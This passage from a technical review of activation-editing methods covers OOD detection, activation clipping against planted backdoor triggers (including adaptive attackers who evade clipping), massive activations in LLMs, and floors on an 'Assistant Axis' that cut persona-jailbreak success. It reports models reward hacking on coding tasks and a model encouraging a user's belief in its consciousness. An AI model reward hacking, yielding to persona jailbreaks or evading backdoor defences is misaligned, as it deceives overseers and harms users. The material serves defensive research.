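A year later, *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced ASH. One version zeroes the lowest 90% of each image's activations and scales up the rest, so it enlarges the part of the range that ReAct cuts. *VRA* (2023) suppresses both ends and amplifies the middle. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) helps explain this variety by deriving the best reshaping under several assumptions about how activations on unfamiliar inputs are distributed. With strong regularisation, the best reshaping flattened the high values in every case, but zeroing the low values helped only if the unfamiliar distribution had heavier tails.

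ASH's success probably came more from the scaling than the zeroing. *AdaSCALE* (2025) reports that the later method SCALE dropped the zeroing because it made detection worse, and improved on ASH without losing accuracy. SCALE multiplies all of an image's activations by a factor that depends on the ratio of their total to the total of the highest ones. In the toy example, if only the single highest activation counts as high, that ratio is 3.3 for the familiar image and 1.1 for the unfamiliar one. The spikes are therefore useful for detection even without clipping. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) presents another scaling method, which matches or beats activation-shaping methods that need training data or extra gradient computation.

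Capping has performed worse in recent tests. On the industrial images of *ICONIC-444* (2026), it helps little because familiar and unfamiliar inputs have largely overlapping activations. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) tried a 90th-percentile cap with nine detection scores on two types of classifier, and average performance got worse for all nine on both. However, that study capped an earlier feature map rather than the second-to-last layer's output. Sun, Guo and Li had already found that capping earlier layers works less well, so this isn't a direct failure to replicate their results.

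The related methods also depend on the architecture. *CORE* (2026) reports that ASH falls to near chance on a vision transformer because it relies on most activations being near zero, as they are after ReLU. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that if activations can be negative, their total can be close to zero or negative, and SCALE's ratio is then no longer meaningful. Its own method sorts an image's activations and replaces the highest with the typical highest value on familiar images, the second highest with the typical second highest, and so on, so it uses no cutoff.

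### Capping activations to disable a planted trigger

In a backdoor attack, someone adds images with a hidden pattern (the trigger), such as a small patch, to a classifier's training data, usually with a false label. The trained network behaves normally on images without the trigger but gives the attacker's chosen label when the trigger is present. To work on any image, the trigger must outweigh all the evidence for the correct label, and it often does so by driving some units far above their normal range.

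*MM-BD* (2022) therefore gave every neuron its own upper limit, as low as possible without hurting accuracy on a small set of clean images. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, refined the way the limits are learned. They search for limits that minimise

(change in class scores on clean images)² + λ · (largest margin)

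The margin is the gap between the highest class score and the second highest. For each class, the method starts from random images and alters them to make this gap as large as possible, then lowers the clipping limits to shrink the gap. It adjusts λ as it runs to keep accuracy on the clean images above a set level, such as 95%. The defender doesn't need to know what the trigger is, or even whether there is one.

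Wang and colleagues compared this with Fine-Pruning, an older defence that removes whole neurons that seem unnecessary for clean images. The table shows the percentage of triggered images that still received the attacker's label on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs.

| Trigger | No defence | Pruning whole neurons | Clipping | Clipping with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.4 | 86.5 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
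| Blended patch | 95.1 | 84.4 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Patch, with correct training labels | 94.1 | 13.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Slight warping of the image | 96.3 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Different trigger for each image | 94.3 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Faint chessboard over the whole image | 99.3 | 55.5 | 26.2 | 0.5 |

Pruning fails on the patches because some neurons respond strongly to both clean images and the trigger. Removing such a neuron would hurt normal accuracy, and keeping it leaves the trigger working. A cap keeps its normal range and removes only the excess. This is among the best practical evidence for editing part of a range, though the two defences also choose different neurons. Clipping isn't free either. On a network with no backdoor, it lowered accuracy from 91.4% to 87.5%, while pruning lowered it only to 90.6%. (Pruning had 500 clean images to work with, and clipping had 50.)

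The chessboard trigger changes each pixel by at most 3 levels out of 255. It raises activations only slightly above those on clean images, so no cap can remove it without also cutting normal activity. Results for this trigger varied between networks, with a standard deviation of 36 points. When the attack targeted images of only one class, it still succeeded on 58% of them after clipping.

The last column of the table shows the results of using clipping as a detector. Wang and colleagues run both the original and the clipped network on each image and measure how much clipping shrinks the margin. If the margin shrinks far more than it does on clean images, they flag the image and exclude the original network's answer. This stops nearly all chessboard attacks, but only 67% of the triggered images then get their correct label.

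An attacker who knows about the defence can also train the network to keep triggered activations under the limits. Wang and colleagues simulated an attacker with full control of training and access to the defender's clean images. As they increased the penalty on high activations, the attack's success against clipping rose from 2% to 53%, but the network's ordinary accuracy fell from 90% to 78%, which might make a buyer suspicious. The comparison method still kept the attack's success below 6%.

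Triggers can also push activations far below normal if the activation function allows it. In a network with LeakyReLU, which passes on a tenth of any negative input, Wang and colleagues had to learn a floor as well as a cap for each unit. Together, the two limits cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 5%. *PAD-FT* (2024) avoids the need for a separate clean dataset by selecting a clean subset of the available data and learning the limits from that.

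### A few enormous activations in language models

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found extreme values that networks need to work properly. They call a value in the residual stream a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, at most four of its roughly 40,000 activations at a given layer are massive. The largest is about 2,600, and the median is 0.2. The massive activations always occur in the same two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. They appear at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

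The researchers changed these values once, at the layer where they first appear.

| Model | Edit | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | none | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| | set to zero | too large to compute | 36.75% |
| | set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | none | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| | set to mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

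Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm, but this is a weak control because it moves each value by only about 0.2, instead of by hundreds or thousands. Setting the largest activations to their means is more informative. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B has a standard deviation of 141 across texts, so fixing it at its mean often moves it by 100 or more, yet this has no effect. The model depends on the value being present but makes no visible use of its variation. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as biases, which are constants the network adds regardless of the input.

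Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models. Fixing the values at their means barely changed perplexity on Wikipedia text in any of them, but the effect of setting the values to zero varied widely between models.

| Model | Original perplexity | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
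| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

The size of a model's largest activations doesn't determine how much zeroing them harms it. The Gemma 3 models have activations above 65,000, too large for a common 16-bit number format, yet zeroing them hardly affects the 12-billion-parameter version. LLaMA-2-7B's largest activations are about 25 times smaller, but the model fails without them. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would be damaged, only a weak tendency for the damage to be worse where the values rise and fall abruptly.

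Even if an edit at one layer does no harm, the values it removes may still matter, because later layers may rebuild them. GPT-2 was one of the models that Owen and colleagues found almost unaffected. But *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) held GPT-2's three most extreme coordinates at zero or their median after every layer, and the model's loss rose from 3.8 to 8.3 (perplexity from about 45 to 4,000). Doing the same to random coordinates raised the loss by at most 0.18. The test used only eight sequences, and it was also a much heavier edit because it changed those coordinates on every token.

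### What the enormous values are for

The leading explanation involves attention sinks. An attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far, even if none of them is relevant, and many heads put most of it on the first token, which is then called an attention sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe how massive activations can produce one. Before each attention layer, a normalisation step divides the token's vector by its overall size. If two or three coordinates are in the thousands, the others shrink to almost nothing, and the normalised vector is nearly the same whatever the word was. Heads can then use that token as a fixed place to put spare attention.

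The intervention in *Transient Reserves* supports this account in Llama-3-8B, where it reduced attention to the first token from 0.675 to 0.049. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the same edit left the attention sinks intact but still ruined prediction, so massive activations must have another function in those models. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that these activations make a network more stable by keeping its neurons' inputs far from the point where the neurons switch on or off. When the researchers zeroed the four largest activations in a small GPT, the share of predictions that survived a deliberate disturbance fell from 59% to 2%. But accuracy also fell from 63% to 26%, and a badly damaged model may be unstable for many reasons.

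Networks can learn to work without massive activations, as they can without negative gate values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and changed where normalisation happens. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 92, while perplexity stayed at about 10 and attention sinks remained nearly as common. Turning off weight decay, which normally discourages large weights, raised the largest activation to 12,275, made perplexity slightly worse and reduced the number of sinks.

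### Setting a limit that spares the working parts

ReAct and the backdoor defences move activations back towards their usual range, as does fixing a massive activation at its mean. But zeroing a massive activation moves it far outside that range, so some of the damage may be spoofing in Li and Janson's sense.

A clipping limit therefore has to be based on comparable activations. At the layer of LLaMA2-7B that Sun, Chen and colleagues examined, about 99% of activations are smaller than 1.1, but a value of 2,600 is normal for one coordinate on the first token. A single ReAct-style cap at that percentile would cut this value to 1.1, which is practically the same as zeroing it. A separate limit for each coordinate, learned by the method of Wang and colleagues, should leave it unchanged, because lowering it would change the model's output on clean text. But a limit that ignores position would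 also allow 2,600 in that coordinate on a noun in the middle of a sentence, where it would be very strange.

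## Are partial-range edits more precise, or only smaller?

Partial-range edits can be more precise than other edits of the same size, but the best evidence comes from steering, where researchers have held the size fixed. Nobody appears to have run the same test on band masking, so part of its advantage over whole-unit ablation may come from making a smaller change.

A smaller edit should do less damage even if the activation range it targets has no meaning. Skipping the same number of tokens at random would also reduce the damage.

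### Size and selectivity

The size of an edit depends on how often it acts and how far it moves the activation when it does:

edit size = share of tokens edited × average distance moved on those tokens

To compare edits on different neurons, multiply each size by the length of the neuron's output vector.

One edit is more selective than another if it has smaller side effects when both cause the same drop on the target. The drop has to be the same because side effects usually grow with the strength of an edit. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined eleven kinds of damage to Gemma 2 models into one score. For methods with adjustable strength, this score generally rose with the effect on the target.

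Dividing an edit's damage by its effect doesn't show whether the edit is precise or only small, because the ratio favours weak edits. An edit that removed 2% of the target and harmed nothing would get a perfect score. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses such a ratio, called collateral per effect. Testing at a single strength can also mislead. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), increasing the steering strength at early layers makes a concept more present up to a point, and then less present.

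Suppose a unit takes only the values 2, 3 and 4, and a researcher zeroes it between 2.5 and 3.5 to remove the concept of sport. The test text has 1,000 tokens. The unit is at 3 on 90 of the 100 sport tokens, 30 of the 100 business tokens and 80 of the 800 others. The remaining tokens of each kind are split evenly between 2 and 4, so the average activation is 3 for each kind, and zeroing the unit on any group of tokens changes its activation by about 3 per token.

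| Edit | Sport tokens zeroed | Business tokens zeroed | Other tokens zeroed | Edit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole unit | 100 | 100 | 800 | 3.0 |
| Band | 90 | 30 | 80 | 0.6 |
| Random tokens, same size as the band | 20 | 20 | 160 | 0.6 |
| Random tokens, same number of sport tokens | 90 | 90 | 720 | 2.7 |
| True label, same number of sport tokens | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

The random edit of equal size zeroes fewer business tokens than the band edit does (20 against 30), but it isn't more precise, because it also zeroes very few sport tokens. A random edit that zeroed 90 sport tokens would also zero 90 business tokens and 720 others. The band edit is much more precise than that only because sport tokens fall inside the band more often than any other kind. If every kind of text fell inside the band 90% of the time, the band edit would zero as many tokens of each kind as the larger random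 edit.

The last row shows an edit that ignores the unit's value and acts only when the true label is "sport". The gap between it and the band is the loss from using an activation, instead of the true label, to decide when to edit.

Haider and colleagues' band edits lowered target accuracy as much as whole-unit ablation did, but this doesn't settle whether band edits are more precise or only smaller. Once an edit has pushed target accuracy close to zero, a bigger edit does more damage elsewhere without lowering it further, so a weaker whole-unit edit might have done just as well.

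Removing a model's original answer is easy. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), edits to random features, matched to the chosen ones in number and layer, removed the original answer 74–88% of the time in most domains, but they almost never produced the intended replacement.

The damping results in Llama are better evidence of precision, because the average target accuracy stayed well above the floor. Damping only the band lowered target accuracy as much as damping whole units did, with less harm to other topics. A weaker whole-unit edit would presumably have lowered target accuracy less, so it is harder to attribute the band's advantage to the whole-unit edit being stronger than necessary. These results still come from one model and one dataset, without a random control.

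### Tests that hold the size fixed

Other interpretability studies do use controls of matched size, and their methods would be easy to apply to ranges. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares removing chosen SAE features with removing random ones, adding random features until the total vector removed from the residual stream is about as long as it is for the chosen features. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) pairs each chosen neuron, where possible, with another from the same layer whose average absolute activation is within 10% of its own. The equivalent control for a band edit would be to zero an arbitrary band of the same unit that changes activations by the same total amount.

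Comparing an edit with only one or two random controls can easily give the wrong answer in either direction. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) ablated the neurons it had linked to each of 16 constructs and compared the damage with that from ablating 320 random sets of the same size. By the end of the model's training, 8 of the 16 ablations did more damage than every random set. A few random sets were also very harmful because they happened to include neurons the model relied on heavily.

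In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) come closest to a fair test of a partial-range edit. They steered models by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream on only a set fraction of tokens. One of their rules for choosing tokens, Contrastive Feature Projection, measures how far the stream already points towards the desired behaviour and adds the vector only where that projection is below a cutoff τ. In the notation for partial-range edits, R is everything below τ and f(p) = p + a, where a is the fixed strength. Every rule adds the same vector to the same share of tokens, so the edits are nearly equal in size and differ only in which tokens they change.

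This rule and a second one, which also takes recent tokens into account, changed behaviour more and preserved fluency better than the other rules, including one that chose tokens at random. The result held for two models and three target behaviours, and the margin was widest when only a few tokens could be edited. So for edits of equal size, choosing where to intervene by an activation's value can work better than choosing at random. But the projection in this test measures the target behaviour directly, which is easier than picking out sport from one coordinate's overlapping values.

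Random token selection is also a competitive baseline. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that a modest increase in strength makes up for steering fewer randomly chosen tokens. Much of a dense edit is evidently redundant, and random selection can remove some of that redundancy without using any information about activation ranges.

### Is whole-unit ablation a fair baseline?

A band edit may also look good because the usual baseline, zeroing the whole unit, is unnecessarily harsh. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, an early comparison of replacement values, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) studied neurons inside attention layers and proposed peak ablation, which sets a neuron to its most common value. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions after they replaced the values of a random half of these neurons.

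| Replacement value | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| most common value | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| mean | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| zero | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| value from a random input | 26.1 | 24.8 | 39.3 |

The three constants do about equally well because most of these neurons have values centred on zero. Resampling looks much worse, but Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement values from random tokens or random pixels, and values from ordinary text might do far less harm. The ranking also isn't stable. With 90% of neurons replaced, 11.2% of RoBERTa's predictions were correct after zeroing and 6.4% after peak ablation.

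Li and Janson found much larger differences between replacement values when they ablated whole attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 on a name-completion task. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zeroing, 33% as much as using the mean and 18% as much as resampling. By their reasoning, most of the damage from zeroing is spoofing, in which the inserted value misleads later layers. If single units behave the same way, a partial-range edit could outperform whole-unit zeroing mainly because it inserts fewer misleading zeros, and a better constant for the whole unit might close much of the gap.

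Newer comparisons don't consistently favour one replacement value. In reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that mean ablation gave more variable results than zero ablation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found near-perfect agreement between zero and mean ablation in five models (correlations of 0.988 to 0.999) and much weaker agreement in GPT-2 (0.541). However, its "mean" was a single average over all units in the model. That average was almost exactly zero in the five models, so the two edits were practically identical there.

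Some conclusions don't depend on which value replaces a neuron's activation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared zero, mean and counterfactual ablation in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Counterfactual ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its value on a matched alternative input. Under all three, ablating a domain's own neurons lowered accuracy in that domain more than ablating other domains' neurons did.

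Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain why the amount of damage varies so much. They pair each true statement with a false one that differs only in the fact asserted, and measure any replacement value v as a dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner statement minus its value on the original. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the partner statement. If a neuron's value is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, then m = 2, and Δ = −2 when the model reads the true statement. Setting the neuron to zero in that case gives a dose of −2, which replaces the signal for "true" with an exaggerated signal for "false" instead of just removing it.

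If zero is a poor replacement value, zeroing only a band has the same problem as zeroing the whole unit. Both edits change the sport tokens by exactly the same amount, but the band edit leaves tokens outside the band unchanged. Comparing them therefore can't show whether zero was a sensible value for the target.

The two edits also test different things. Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value doesn't depend on the input, and partial if it can. Band masking is partial, because the input determines whether the edit acts at all. If a unit is almost never at zero naturally, a masked zero even indicates that the original value was in the sport band. Later layers may not be able to use that information, but the edit hasn't deleted it. A band edit that does little harm is therefore weak evidence that the unit's information was unimportant.

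No published study appears to compare the side effects of a partial-range edit with those of resample ablation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) comes closest. An appendix compares resampling all of a feature's values with resampling only the positive ones, but it measures how this changes the ranking of features, not the side effects. Resampling a whole unit can be a larger edit than zeroing it, yet it uses only values the model really produces. If resampling the whole unit did less harm than masking a band, unnatural values would matter more than the size of the edit.

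### What a range reveals and what a value does

An activation range may matter because it identifies which inputs are present, or because later layers treat the values in it differently. Only the first explanation fits easily with an MLP neuron, which writes along the same output vector whatever its activation.

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, shifted the values of random MLP neurons up and down while a model answered a factual question, and recorded the probability of the correct answer. They called a neuron linear if the shift and the change in probability had a correlation of at least 0.95 for shifts of up to 2. In six of the seven models, 92–97% of neurons were linear; in the seventh, Qwen2.5-7B, 65% were.

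When a neuron's effect changes linearly with its activation, no band of activations is special, because moving the neuron from 1 to 2 has the same effect as moving it from 5 to 6. But the slope varied between prompts, so the same shift in the same neuron can matter in one context and hardly at all in another.

Zhao and colleagues' explanation of the result points to a weakness in the test. Nearly any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance, and a random neuron in a large model barely moves the output. Linearity weakened with larger shifts and more neurons, though predicted and actual changes still had a correlation of at least 0.7 when they shifted 4,096 neurons at once by up to 0.5. Band masking changes hundreds of units at once and moves each one all the way to zero, so linear predictions are less reliable there.

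Influential neurons are a harder test. Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. They varied these neurons' values and tracked 81 later units (neurons and directions) that the signal could reach. For 68 of these units, the contribution to the verdict changed roughly linearly while the influential neurons stayed within their natural range. The response levelled off beyond a full reversal of the signal.

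*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) provides the best counterevidence. The researchers picked the 16 neurons in the outputs of Llama 3.2 3B's attention heads that a linear estimate ranked highest for translating English into French. Shifting some of them in the supposedly helpful direction lowered the correct word's score. The score followed a curve as the shift grew, and the best shift for one neuron depended on how far they had shifted another in a different layer.

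These findings can all be true because most neurons have small, nearly linear effects, while some of the most influential ones have curved effects that depend on other neurons. Ernst and colleagues show this pattern for a sample of neurons in one model on one task, so it isn't clear how common it is. A curved effect means that moderate and large shifts in activation can affect the same output differently, not that each band of activation stands for its own concept.

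One could distinguish the two claims by setting the unit to its typical sport value while the model reads a business story, and to its typical business value while it reads a sport story. If the effect depends on the value, later layers do treat the ranges differently. If it depends on the story, the range only indicated the context, and any better way of detecting the context should give a better edit.

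### Jumps at the edges of a band

Band masking creates a jump at each edge of the band. With a band from 1.5 to 6.5, an activation of 6.4 becomes 0, while one of 6.6 stays at 6.6. A change of wording that would have moved the activation by 0.2 now moves it by 6.6. The jump is the size of the edge value, so it is largest for bands far from zero. Adaptive damping halves the jump. Caps, floors and one-sign clamps have no jump, because they make only a small change to an activation just past the limit.

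Editing many units at once makes the problem worse. On a sport story, Haider and colleagues' method would zero nearly all of Llama's selected units. It would spare only the few whose values were unusual for sport, so the edit removes the typical part of the signal and keeps the outliers. A small change in the text can also change which units are spared. These combinations of zeroed and unchanged units never occurred in training.

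When two units cancel each other out, editing one can also expose the other's contribution. Suppose two SAE features contribute 5 and −5 along the same line in the residual stream, so their sum is zero. If only one is inside its band, masking leaves a net contribution of 5 or −5.

Delisle and Tan found this kind of cancellation in real SAEs. In models with massive activations, one direction accounts for most of the variation in the residual stream, and an SAE may reconstruct that direction by adding together dozens of features whose other parts cancel. Ablating one of these features can do a lot of damage, which makes it look important, but in GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features by this measure had no match in a second SAE trained from a different random start. In the four models tested, removing only the part of a feature outside the dominant direction reproduced 88–100% of the average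 damage, as expected if the damage came from broken cancellation. Ablating a whole feature can also break the cancellation, but a band edit can break it on some tokens and not on others.

### Later layers can compensate

Self-repair makes it harder to match two edits by their effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three attention heads in GPT-2 that help the model finish a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. Ablating all three changes the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

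Ahmad and colleagues think that some later units always oppose the signal in proportion to its strength, so in such cases an ablation reduces their opposition rather than switching anything on. One neuron's contribution to the true/false verdict in Gemma 2 9B rose from −2.1 to +3.9 as they reversed the signal more and more strongly. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also reports correction between layers during ordinary processing, several times on nearly every token.

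This disagreement matters for comparing a small edit with a large one. If later layers always restore 70% of what an edit removes, effects of 10 and 2 shrink to 3 and 0.6, and their ratio stays the same. If backups respond only to a severe loss, ablating the whole unit could trigger them while a band edit did not, and the band edit would look stronger than it is. Proportional repair seems more likely for edits within the natural range, given the straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues measured. But zeroing often takes a unit outside that range, where the lines no longer hold.

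The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. Haider and colleagues made their main edits near the end of the network, where few layers remain to compensate. In GPT-2's early layers, their band edit removed far less of the target than whole-unit ablation did, and self-repair may be part of the reason.

Compensation also depends on what an edit removes, not just how much. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real set in damage, change to the output and depth. They then looked for heads that became more important after each ablation. This identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.94 when they removed the real set, but the average was 0.40, no better than guessing, when they removed the matched sets.

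### Equal removal at lower cost

Someone who only wants a model to stop doing something may not care why a band edit does less damage. For that purpose, the band edit is better if it removes the target as effectively as whole-unit ablation and does less harm to ordinary text. Size also doesn't fully explain the results of some controlled studies. Eshraghi and colleagues found that value-based choices beat random ones of equal size, and the grammar damage that Kong and colleagues measured in Llama and Mistral persisted under a control matched on perplexity.

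However, the practical argument for band edits requires more than beating whole-unit zeroing, which is easy to beat. At the same drop on the target, a band edit also has to beat a weaker whole-unit edit and an edit on random tokens. Neither of these needs a band, so a band edit that doesn't beat both can't justify the labelled examples it requires. In most of Fereidouni and colleagues' steering tests, restricting the edit to the band didn't help.

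The explanation also affects how much we can trust the edit on new text, because a band that detects sport among four kinds of news story may also include recipes or legal contracts.

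## Do caps and floors steer a model with fewer side effects than adding a vector?

Caps and floors don't clearly have fewer side effects than adding a vector. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) compared all three as ways to stop a model from cheating on programming tasks. Caps worked about as well as addition, and floors worked less well.

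Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) introduced the technique in *The Assistant Axis*. They used a floor to cut harmful replies to one kind of attack by nearly 60% while preserving scores on four benchmarks. Their main results don't include the same benchmarks for adding a vector, so we can't tell from them whether that would have lowered scores more.

### Three rules for one projection

All three edits change the projection p of the residual stream vector h onto a direction v of length one:

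- Addition of strength s: h′ = h + s·v, so p′ = p + s
- Cap at τ: h′ = h − max(0, p − τ)·v, so p′ = min(p, τ)
- Floor at τ: h′ = h + max(0, τ − p)·v, so p′ = max(p, τ)

A floor of 4 lifts a projection of 1 to 4 and leaves 6 alone. Adding 3 moves both, to 4 and 9.

| Projection before | Add 3 | Floor at 4 | Subtract 3 | Cap at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 6.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
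| 6 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

A cap makes sense along a direction where high projections are a problem, such as a direction for cheating, and a floor makes sense where low projections are a problem.

Meek and colleagues give three reasons to expect fewer side effects from a cap or floor than from adding a vector. Small edits are less likely to push activations into states the model doesn't normally reach. An edit that acts on fewer tokens has fewer chances to cause unintended effects over a long run. And a cap or floor keeps the projection within a known range, so there is less behaviour to check.

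Addition has the advantage of preserving the differences between tokens. Adding 3 turns projections of 1 and 3.5 into 4 and 6.5. A floor of 4 turns both into 4, so later layers can't distinguish them along this direction. A floor can also change an individual token more than addition does, since it would move a projection of −10 by 14.

Caps and floors have a clearer advantage when researchers edit several layers at once. If the layers share a direction and nothing between them counteracts the edits, adding 3 along that direction at each of eight layers moves the projection by 24, while a floor of 4 at each layer raises it to 4 at most.

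### Finding the Assistant Axis

Developers train chat models to play a helpful AI assistant by default. Lu and colleagues call this character the Assistant, and they looked for a direction in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B that measures how closely the model keeps to it.

1. They listed 275 other roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and wrote five instructions for each that told the model to play it.
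2. The model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 responses per role. It also answered them 1,200 times as itself.
3. A second model judged which responses fully played the role. The researchers averaged the residual stream over the tokens of those responses to get one vector per role.
4. At each layer, they subtracted the average of these role vectors from the average for the model's default responses. The result is the Assistant Axis.

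The role vectors give a similar direction without the default responses. They vary most along a direction that runs from characters like bards and ghosts to ones like evaluators and consultants. This direction's cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

The researchers first steered by adding a vector. Pushing the models away from the Assistant end made them more likely to claim a human past or an invented name, and a strong push made Llama and Gemma write mystical prose. Pushing towards the Assistant end made them resist persona jailbreaks, prompts that tell a model to play a character who would agree to a harmful request. Without steering, these jailbreaks produced harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with at most 4.5% for the same requests without a jailbreak.

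Models also moved along the axis when nobody was attacking them. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the Assistant end when asked for help with code or writing, but moved away from it when the conversation resembled therapy or pressed them about their own awareness. Models that were further from the Assistant end after one turn tended to answer harmful questions more often on the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

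The link is only moderate, partly because the axis measures distance from the Assistant rather than harmfulness. Angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers.

### A floor near the Assistant's usual value

Lu and colleagues call their edit activation capping, although it is a floor in this report's terms. They based the floor on the projections of 912,000 responses, most of them role-played. They tried setting it at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of those projections, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. Editing a single layer had little useful effect, so they applied the floor at every token in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all between about 70% and 90% of the way through each network.

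At these settings, harmful replies to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Scores did not drop on any of the four benchmarks, which test instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly improved some of the scores.

The 60% is a relative reduction. If jailbreaks succeed 65% to 89% of the time without the edit, roughly a quarter to a third still succeed with it, which is far more than the rate without a jailbreak.

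The researchers also replayed several conversations that had gone wrong, with the same user messages. In one, the unedited Qwen encouraged a user's belief that it was becoming conscious and dismissed the family's concerns. With the floor, it hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, Llama missed the signs of a mental health emergency, but with the floor it recognised them and suggested contact with other people. These are a few selected examples, so we can't tell from them how often the floor helps.

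A limit at the 25th percentile sounds lenient, but Lu and colleagues report that it falls close to the average projection of the Assistant's own replies. (That is an oddly low rank for the Assistant, because the axis places its replies above role-played ones on average. The percentiles may run downwards from the Assistant end.)

A floor so close to the average probably changes a lot of ordinary text, though the main results don't include a count of the tokens it changed. Suppose that projections on ordinary text follow a bell curve, and that the whole curve moves down by two standard deviations when the model drifts out of character. The table shows how far each edit would move a token on average under these assumptions, in standard deviations.

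| Edit | Ordinary tokens changed | Average move on ordinary text | Average move on drifted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor at the ordinary average | 50% | 0.40 | 2.01 |
| Floor 1 standard deviation lower | 16% | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| Floor 2 standard deviations lower | 2% | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Add 2 standard deviations | 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In this example, a floor at the average moves drifted text about as far as adding the vector does, but it moves ordinary text only a fifth as far, even though it changes half of all ordinary tokens. A lower floor would change less ordinary text but also correct less of the drift.

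### What the benchmarks leave out

None of the four benchmarks tests fiction or role-play, the abilities a floor on this axis seems most likely to harm. Lu and colleagues found that requests to write in a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant end, so the floor would act on many of those replies. In one replayed conversation, Qwen still accepted the role of an information broker under the floor while declining to help with insider trading, but one conversation can't show whether the model's stories got worse.

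The researchers also used these same tests to choose the limit and the layers. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested this kind of choice for vector addition. For each of four models and seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, Raj chose the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering any of three benchmarks by more than a set amount, then tested that fixed setting on new questions.

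| Largest loss allowed | Settings that still worked and stayed within the limit |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 76.8% |

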